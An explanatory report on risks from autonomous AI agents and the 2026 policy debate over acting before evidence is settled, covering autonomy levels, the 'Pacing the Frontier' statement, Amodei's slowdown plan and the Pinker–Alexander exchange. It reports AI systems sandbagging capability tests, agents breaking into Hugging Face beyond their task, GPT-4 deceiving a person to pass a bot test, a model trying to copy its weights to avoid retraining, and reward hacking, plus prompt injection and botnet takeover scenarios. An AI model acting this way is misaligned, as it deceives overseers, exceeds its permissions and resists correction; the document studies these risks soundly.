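# Which Risks from Autonomous AI Systems Justify Action Now, and How to Decide When Experts Disagree

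## Autonomous AI systems and the problem of acting before the evidence is settled

An autonomous AI system, or AI agent, plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. Most agents consist of a general-purpose AI model, the kind that powers a chatbot, plus software that lets the model use tools such as a web browser or a store of notes. Companies now use agents for programming, customer service and research. Experts disagree about how dangerous agents are and how much anyone needs to know before restricting them.

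### What makes a system autonomous

Suppose a householder wants a broken dishwasher repaired this week for less than £150. A chatbot returns a list of repairers and perhaps a draft email. An agent receives the goal, tools (a browser, an email account, a calendar and a payment card), and permission to write to tradespeople and spend up to £150. It searches for repairers, writes to three of them, checks the replies against the calendar, books a visit and pays the deposit. If the repairer cancels, it tries the next one, and it may do all this without contacting the householder before a repairer arrives.

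The same agent could have much less freedom. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a choice that designers make, separate from how capable the model is. It keeps the agent's model and tools fixed and varies only the user's role. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out levels of increasing autonomy. At the lower levels, an agent may only observe, or analyse and propose. At successively higher levels, it may act after a human approves, act alone within set limits, and pass some of its authority to other agents. In the dishwasher example, the agent could draft the booking, wait for the householder to click "confirm" before booking, book alone for under £150, or engage a second agent to haggle.

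The distinction between capability and permission matters for policy because a householder, a company or a law can change a permission without changing the model. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) concludes from this that organisations should give an agent no more autonomy than they are prepared to answer for. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous.

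The usual measure of what agents can do is the length of the software tasks they finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gave the best systems of late 2025 a 50% success rate on tasks of just over two hours, and 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The *Preliminary Report* published in July by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited a finding that this length doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, two hours would grow to one or two working days within a year, and the strongest agents of late 2026 do often finish software tasks of that length. These tasks are well specified, though, and in July the Panel still listed reliability, work with physical systems and complex projects among agents' weak points.

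### Misuse, malfunction and systemic effects

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of the 2026 edition, over 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations and covers only risks that arise with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, so agreement between the report and the Panel is weaker confirmation than if the two were fully separate.

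Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm comes about.

**Misuse**, which they call malicious use, is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as fraud or a cyberattack. An agent can also be the target. For example, a thief could hide instructions on a repairer's website that make the householder's agent pay the wrong account. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

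**Malfunction** covers failures that nobody intended. Many are plain errors, such as booking the wrong week or paying twice. An agent's errors tend to cost more than a chatbot's because they take effect before anyone has looked at them. Other malfunctions come from misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developer or user did not intend. ("Aim" here describes a pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness.) Bengio and colleagues give two ways this can happen:

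- Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that the answers were right, without making the answers right more often.
- A system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place and ignored it.

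Loss of control is the extreme case of malfunction, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Panel's press release of September 2026, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, uses a broader definition, in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" the system. An agent that evaded its limits for some weeks before engineers shut it down might meet the Panel's definition but fall well short of Bengio and colleagues' definition.

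Both bodies think loss of control requires three things together: the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use it that way, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February, on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capability. By September the Panel judged that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all been present in a real system, when agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither body predicted severe loss of control, so their judgements conflict less than they seem to. But the February judgement rests on evidence too old to describe the systems in use now.

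**Systemic effects** come from widespread use and can occur even if every system works as intended. The report's examples are lost jobs and a decline in people's ability to think and choose for themselves. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) Reliance on a few models also means that one flaw can appear in thousands of products at once.

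Six risks from autonomous AI systems recur in the argument over whether to act now, and they fit this classification unevenly.

| Risk | Class | How the harm would come about |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exceeding their authority | Malfunction; loss of control at the extreme | An agent takes actions that nobody permitted |
| Ordinary agent errors | Malfunction | An agent does its permitted job wrongly |
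| AI-run cyberattacks | Mostly misuse | A person directs agents to break into computer systems |
| Autonomous weapons | Outside the classification | A weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each one |
| Biological weapons | Misuse | An AI system helps a person make or spread a pathogen |
| Automated AI research | A cause of other risks | AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems |

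Autonomous weapons are missing from the table because of scope. The *International AI Safety Report* has no section on them, and the Panel's mandate covers only the non-military domain, so their absence from both doesn't show that the risk is small. Automated AI research is an unusual entry because it need not hurt anyone directly. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a possible feedback loop, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and note that it could bring loss of control closer. It would also leave less time to gather evidence about the other risks in the table.

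### The evidence dilemma

The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Evidence about harm also usually arrives slowly. Policymakers can act early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence that may come too late, a choice that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma.

Acting early can lock in ineffective rules. Some governments, for example, set requirements for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. That made sense while larger training runs were the main source of progress, but developers have since found that they can also improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer each time it answers. A training threshold does not count this computation, so a legislature that wrote one into law would have to amend the law to cover it.

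Waiting for proof can leave society exposed, sometimes permanently. The clearest case is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can remove its safeguards fairly easily, and if proof of a dangerous capability emerges a month after release, the developer cannot withdraw the model, which would be the most direct remedy.

Waiting may not produce better evidence. Developers hold much of the relevant information and disclose only some of it. Tests before release also predict behaviour in real use poorly. High scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, but a test can also miss a dangerous ability. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues cite, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. A government that waits for a test to show a dangerous ability is relying on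 a method that may become less reliable as systems become more capable.

The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" because evaluators can build tests that resemble real work, researchers can examine what happens inside models, and companies and governments can track systems after release. All of this takes money and access, and some of it probably takes legal powers. "Act or wait" is therefore a poor description of the choice, since a government that wants better evidence has to act to get it.

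### What "action" can mean

Funding research is a mild form of action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting Singapore organised in May, lists the scientific problems its participants consider most pressing. Incident reporting is slightly more demanding because companies must disclose serious failures. The EU will require it of firms that sell high-risk AI systems there. One reason for incident reporting, which the Panel gives in its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

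Stronger measures include independent testing before release, legal liability for harm, and limits on what agents may do in places such as power grids and banks. Governments can also build resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Another option is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or event is observed. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, typically based on such promises. The most restrictive measures limit development itself. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that nobody should build systems able to write and run their own code beyond preset constraints, though it accepts agents that leave people some control.

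How much evidence a measure needs depends on what would be lost if the risk proves small, and on how easily a government can undo the measure. Suppose a country sets up incident reporting and agents turn out to be harmless. It has paid for some paperwork and a register with few entries, which is itself useful evidence. If the country had instead banned the development of advanced agents, it would have given up whatever those agents could have contributed to medicine and science. Evidence that easily justifies the register may be far too weak to justify the ban, although formal decision rules differ on how to weigh such losses against a disputed probability. An inexpensive measure may also be ineffective. The Panel found dozens of AI governance instruments already in use, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured.

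### Where the experts part ways

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Some experts think AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others find human extinction plausible. Evidence could in principle settle this disagreement, but surveys of experts' probability estimates only show how wide it is.

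Even if people agreed on the facts, they would still disagree about values, and no experiment can settle that disagreement. Imagine two ministers who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade at 1%. One finds that risk intolerable and would give up a great deal to reduce it. The other gives priority to the women and children already harmed by AI-made sexual imagery, or to the patients who could benefit from earlier cancer detection.

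People who share an estimate of the risk and care about it equally can still disagree about what a measure would achieve. One person may expect a licensing scheme to restrain careless developers, while another expects those developers to move abroad. The Hugging Face breach produced a dispute partly of this kind. The Panel discussed the breach mainly as a case of misalignment. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the failure lay in corporate oversight, and that the Panel had sidelined corporate liability, a remedy with a long record, in favour of technical fixes. Both sides accept that the agents broke in, but they disagree about what caused the breach, which is a question of fact, and about which remedy would prevent the next one.

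These disagreements have led to four positions on what to do. People who would act before catastrophic risks are proved argue that some harms would leave no chance to try again, and that the first proof of such a risk might be the catastrophe itself. They want binding safeguards now, and some also want limits on the development of frontier models. People who call AI catastrophe science fiction reply that it would require abilities that AI systems have not shown and may never develop. They would rather use laws and funding to address the harms that companies and users of AI cause today.

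Advocates of resilience through ordinary policymaking expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did, giving institutions time to adapt. They favour defences that are useful whatever the source of the harm, and they distrust nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Supporters of acting on agreed evidence want governments and developers to decide in advance which observations would trigger which measures. That could avoid both errors of the evidence dilemma, provided the warning sign appears and somebody notices it before the harm occurs.

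## The case for acting before catastrophic risks are proved

Someone can support early action against an AI catastrophe without thinking one is likely. The case requires a chance too large to ignore, harm that nobody could repair, and measures that would take longer to prepare than any warning would allow. It resembles the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse leaving people exposed to serious harm, but it is narrower because it applies only above a minimum probability.

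### The argument, premise by premise

A deliberately minimal version concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task.

1. People will develop superintelligence sooner or later. Nothing in principle rules it out, and nobody should count on politics to prevent it.
2. It could come soon. Reasonable uncertainty puts the chance at 1% or more within five years, and so at no less than that within ten.
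3. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it. Even if progress is gradual, people might hand over so much of the economy and government to AI systems that they lose any real say.
4. Society should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Such a risk warrants urgent research and precaution.
5. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is a credible near-term risk.

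It follows that AI risk warrants urgent research and precaution, though not which precautions.

The 1% is the chance that superintelligence is built within the decade, not the chance that it causes extinction. If superintelligence, once built, had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction within the decade would be 0.1%. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size) would be 8 million lives. One critic of the argument guesses that the chance of extinction within ten years is one in ten million, which makes the expected loss 800 lives. That critic still favours some research and precaution, but sees no urgent need to add to what people already do. The two sides can therefore agree that extinction would be terrible but differ ten-thousandfold on how much weight it should get in a budget.

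Few critics reject premise 1 outright, and most of the dispute is over premise 2. A sceptic can divide the probability of superintelligence equally among all the decades in which it might appear, and so get a prior (the probability before anyone looks at specific evidence) far below 1% for its arrival in any one decade. This requires either a very long future or a lot of weight on superintelligence never arriving. If it is certain to arrive eventually, a share below 1% requires more than 100 decades, or a thousand years, and a share of 0.1% requires ten thousand years. Giving a lot of weight to its never arriving is a substantive claim that needs its own argument. One defender of the premise starts instead from a 25% chance within a century. Equal shares give 2.5% per decade, and a fivefold cut for the coming decade leaves 0.5%. That is half the 1% in premise 2, but few people would find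 a risk urgent at 1% and negligible at 0.5%.

Giving every decade the same probability is also hard to defend. Superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen surprising progress in AI, and when some serious researchers think that progress could lead to superintelligence, than in a decade picked at random.

Sceptics reply that quick progress can mislead. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, might do, and a century passed before engineers built ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. Sceptics add that current models lack the essential ability to notice what they cannot do and learn it efficiently, so improvement in other abilities is no evidence that superintelligence is near. A promising start can stall for a hundred years, but that doesn't show that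 a 1% forecast would have been too high in 1843, since events with a 1% chance should fail to happen 99 times in 100. And the missing ability is a reason to put the chance of superintelligence far below 1% only for someone who is almost certain that the ability is necessary and that nobody will supply it within ten years.

Such certainty is difficult to justify in 2026. In June the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Premise 2 looks sound to that extent, but it is also nearly impossible to refute, because ten years without superintelligence would be the expected outcome under a 1% estimate.

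To accept Premise 3, a person need only admit to having no good reason to be sure that humanity will survive. Critics may be right that no quantitative model built on data shows a high risk of extinction, but the figure of one in ten million is also a guess. A bigger problem is that "cannot be confident" fits a 5% chance of disaster as well as a 90% chance, so a finance minister cannot tell from the premise how much to spend.

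Critics of premise 4 say that the risk isn't neglected, because companies, universities and some governments already work on AI safety. They also say that more effort would not help, because researchers can't study a technology that doesn't exist, and governments could regulate it only by banning AI research, which would leave no way to learn when to lift the ban. The point about neglect matters to a donor deciding where to give next, but it is no reason for society as a whole to stop spending.

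The objection about usefulness was stronger a few years ago. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, held a similar view of the models of 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares slowing down to address misalignment in those models with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems well enough that researchers can learn a great deal from them.

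The remaining premise, premise 5, is too broad because "precaution" covers both an incident register and a worldwide ban. The five premises include no cost estimates for either, so they don't establish which of them a 1% chance justifies.

### Why its supporters would not wait

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority alongside nuclear war and pandemics, but proposed no restrictions. Time reported that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

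A year later Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*, a policy proposal that already contained most of what early-action advocates said in 2026. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, and asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted developers to have to show that their systems were safe, and rules that would tighten automatically when AI reached set capabilities and relax if progress slowed. For exceptionally capable future systems, they wanted governments to be ready to license development and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared.

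One argument for acting before proof is that some harms cannot be undone. Aviation became safe largely because investigators found the causes of crashes and regulators then changed the rules. That method requires survivors who can change things, and neither extinction nor a permanent loss of control would leave any. The argument is much weaker for very large but repairable harms, such as an attack that shuts down banks for a month. Delaying useful technology also does irreversible harm. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

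A second reason to act early is that preparation takes time. In June 2026 Amodei worried that the first government actions on AI were already at least a year behind the technology. To enforce a slowdown, governments would have to pass a law, and they would also have to know where the large stocks of AI chips are, find ways to check what developers run on them, and agree on what counts as a breach. None of this can be improvised in the month after an alarming test result. Preparing early is also fairly safe, because being able to verify a limit does not commit a government to any particular one.

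The remaining support for acting early is competition between AI companies, which Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two companies would most like to race while the other slows, then for both to slow, then for both to race, and would least like to slow alone. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer a joint slowdown. But the companies may rank these outcomes differently. If both fear the race enough to prefer a joint slowdown even to racing while the other slows, each only needs to be sure that the other is slowing too, and inspections could provide that assurance. If each would still rather race while the other slows, inspections have to come with penalties.

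A company can slow down alone for a while. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training its models. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Pausing after an accident harms a company much less than falling a year behind its rivals, so these cases qualify the claim about competition but don't refute it.

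### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacked the tools for a joint slowdown. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

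The signatories did not ask any company to slow down, and they set no date or threshold at which anyone should. They also did not mention extinction. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

The signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. Dawn Song of Meta and Anca Dragan of Google, who both co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains a copy of the list from the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic,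 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. According to Willison, the list had 1,324 signatories by early August.

In a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many of those who didn't sign work in sales or administration, and not signing doesn't show disagreement. Still, Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, so the list is better evidence that many senior researchers are alarmed than it is of what a typical employee thinks.

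The Decoder noted that the signatories also disagree with one another. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Both could sign because the statement concerned only the means of slowing down.

Some politicians went further than the signatories. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Gottheimer, a member of the US Congress, backed the statement and also called for mandatory rules. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

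### Amodei's warning and plan

Amodei had previously wanted the option of a slowdown, but on 12 September he said he wanted one to happen, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He argues that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that 6 to 12 months later, a stronger swarm might be able to take control of the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

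This risk is much more concrete than the one in the five premises. It has a named cause, a route to the harm, a rough cost and a window from March to September 2027. The harm is also smaller, since people could rebuild after a botnet, though Amodei expects the scale of damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without safeguards. He writes of what a swarm "could be capable of" and gives no probability, so the absence of such an attack in 2027 would not prove him wrong. Tests showing that the best swarms fail at the early steps of such an attack would count against his forecast, as would evidence that developers had removed the misalignment, which he assumes will persist.

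His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training methods as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
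3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, pointed out that this did not oblige it to pause or slow its own training runs. Within hours, Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, while training continues. He thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent them on alignment.

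By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general.

### A brake or a halt

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, he expects great benefits, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His position has moved, though, since earlier in 2026, when he described even a substantial slowdown as untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on.

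Others want to stop the development of superintelligence now. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reported that hundreds of scientists, politicians and artists, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for its prohibition. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, they would lift the prohibition only after "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The prohibition would not apply to today's chatbots and agents. However, it would reverse the burden of proof in Amodei's plan, under which development continues unless somebody finds a problem.

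Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objected to Amodei's policy proposals in June, arguing that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not only its deployment. The distinction matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI had never released the most capable model involved, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

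Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose critique Mowshowitz quotes at length, found "Pacing the Frontier" too soft. If engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, he argues, the authorities would close it at once. The comparison works for anyone who accepts those numbers, but the critic who puts the risk at one in ten million does not. Soares also thinks that security measures and oversight would be useless once self-improvement begins in earnest, and Amodei disagrees. The value of a slower pace depends on whether safety research on current models carries over to much stronger ones. If it doesn't, a year's delay only postpones the danger by a year.

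There are positions in between. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, set out a detailed plan for delaying superintelligence and discussed it with Lawfare. Before the breach, Mowshowitz opposed forcing companies to slow down. Afterwards, he thought that OpenAI in particular might have to stop until it had fixed its models' misalignment.

### Do company staff have reason to exaggerate?

A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also calling it powerful. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", as Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted in June, when the company floated the idea of a slowdown days after filing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*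 (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. (Altman did say that OpenAI would postpone its own until 2027 while it focused on safety, according to Choe (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*.)

The suspicion is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on the claim. Readers can assess the five premises without trusting Anthropic, and Bengio, Hinton and the state lawmakers do not sell AI models. Some of the harshest warnings have come from people leaving the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic six weeks after signing "Pacing the Frontier". Veiga (2026) reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that he put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% within a decade and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Such statements are bad publicity for both companies,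 though that does not make his 10% estimate accurate. The "healthy skepticism" that Lawfare recommends towards Amodei does seem right for his window of 6 to 12 months, because it draws on how fast unreleased models are improving, which outsiders can hardly check. Embedded evaluators would help with this problem if they could publish their findings.

Self-interest probably distorts the proposed remedies more than the warning. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and concludes that the industry cannot restrain itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors have government penalties behind them. The second step of the plan raises further suspicion because competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit the pace of their products. Hanley and Rao (2026),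 in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. A legislature that believed the warning could still refuse the exemption and set the limit itself, with fines for breaking it, so that the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

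## The case that AI catastrophe is science fiction

People who call AI catastrophe science fiction mostly accept that AI does harm. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) writes that AI is already harming people and that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day, but he denies that the end of humanity follows. Other critics reject earlier steps in the argument for catastrophe, and any one of their objections can be wrong without weakening the others.

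### Old stories and human motives

Stories about machines that turn on their makers are much older than AI. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which gave the world the word "robot" in 1920, ends with the robots having killed almost everyone. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has exploited this long tradition, so that the public was ready to believe in extinction before anyone offered evidence. The stories also supply human motives. In Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the complaint is that journalists wrote about OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach as if they were a "silicon serial killer". (Whether "rogue" is a fair word for those agents is itself in dispute.)

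Science fiction explains why people find an AI takeover easy to imagine, but an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and a year later he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release that energy. Wells also wrote about a time machine. Someone who knew only that both ideas came from Wells would have had to look at the physics to tell which one engineers would build.

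Fiction may slightly increase the danger. After the breach, a common reply on social media was that the agents had merely learned from hacker stories and science fiction. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic, answers that if models do act out the stories in their training data, people should worry more. Where the attacker got the idea matters little to a company whose servers are under attack. Critics can fairly ask people to distrust their sense of what is plausible here, because a scene they have watched in a dozen films will seem more likely than it is.

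### Intelligence without ambition

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, makes a stronger argument, about machines rather than the people who fear them. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and points out that the goal must come from elsewhere. People want status and territory because natural selection favoured ancestors who competed for them. AI systems have no such history because engineers design them. A commenter in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quotes Pinker mocking the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made much the same argument with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019).

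The usual reply, which the commenter also gives, is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its website online at all times. The agent needs working servers, its own passwords and money for hosting, and it cannot do the job if somebody switches it off. Nobody mentioned power or survival, but a sufficiently capable agent could have reason to protect both. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) first describes AI systems as tools that do only what people tell them, then gives examples of why that is limited reassurance. Developers rewarded one agent for collecting points in a boat race, and it went round in circles to collect them instead of finishing. Researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person to get past a test that blocks bots, and it pretended to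 have poor eyesight so that the person would help.

So Pinker and LeCun are right about lust for domination, but the danger doesn't depend on it. In a 2019 exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. That answer makes safety an engineering question, and the results so far are mixed. According to Platformer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to copy its own weights (its trained parameters) to safety in a controlled test, after being led to believe that a hostile actor would retrain it. Anthropic caught the attempt, but no designer had asked the model to make it.

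Instrumental convergence has limits too. Once an agent has booked a dishwasher repair for under £150, it has no use for more money, and a modest goal with a clear end gives it little reason to resist an off switch. Wanting resources is also very different from killing 8 billion people. Marcus says he has never seen a convincing explanation of how a motive plus superintelligence would lead to the annihilation of the whole species. He thinks the best attempt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but finds its account of the extinction weak. He adds that Yudkowsky, Soares and their allies seem to know nothing about how wars work. This objection is probably the sceptics' hardest to answer, though it applies much less to harms short of extinction.

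### Pinker against Alexander

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI catastrophe. Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that formal debates reward clever put-downs over truth. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

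Pinker argues in his letter that the scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity, like horsepower, which rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that however clever it is, it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that his argument needs no theory of intelligence. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just below human level. He noted that Pinker had doubted in 2022 that larger models would learn to solve problems such as adding one trophy to two, and in 2023 that models would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could add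 the trophies, and by the time of the letter an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander also argued that abilities tend to rise together, since models that translate better also write better sonnets and forecast political events better, often without training aimed at those skills.

This answers the first half of Pinker's argument well. If "good at some problems but not others" was meant to predict that models would stay bad at particular things, the prediction has done badly. It doesn't answer the second half, because a rising trend in test results doesn't show that a system can do without experiments. Alexander's most impressive example, Navier–Stokes, is a problem in mathematics, where Pinker's limit hardly applies because a proof requires no laboratory. To find out how a new pathogen spreads, an AI system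 would have to test it, which takes time and equipment and might attract attention. That could slow a catastrophe down and give people more chances to notice it, but it would not make one impossible.

Pinker's long reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), published on 23 November, opened with the ending of the *AI 2027* scenario in which companies race. In that ending, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, and drones hunt down the survivors. Pinker also cited Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, which have ranged from one in five to one in three, and remarked that the forecast's most likely year was then about six weeks away.

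The ridicule is more effective against the probability estimate than against the argument. A story that detailed is bound to be improbable, since every detail has to come true, but Alexander's case doesn't need the drones or the chemical spray. The dates don't settle much either. The killing in the passage Pinker quotes takes place in 2030, and Pinker acknowledges that the median forecasts behind the scenario were later than 2027.

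Pinker's general objection to such estimates is that they are "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026) highlights the phrase in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the exchange. If Pinker is right, the objection applies to the sceptics' tiny estimates as much as to Alexander's.

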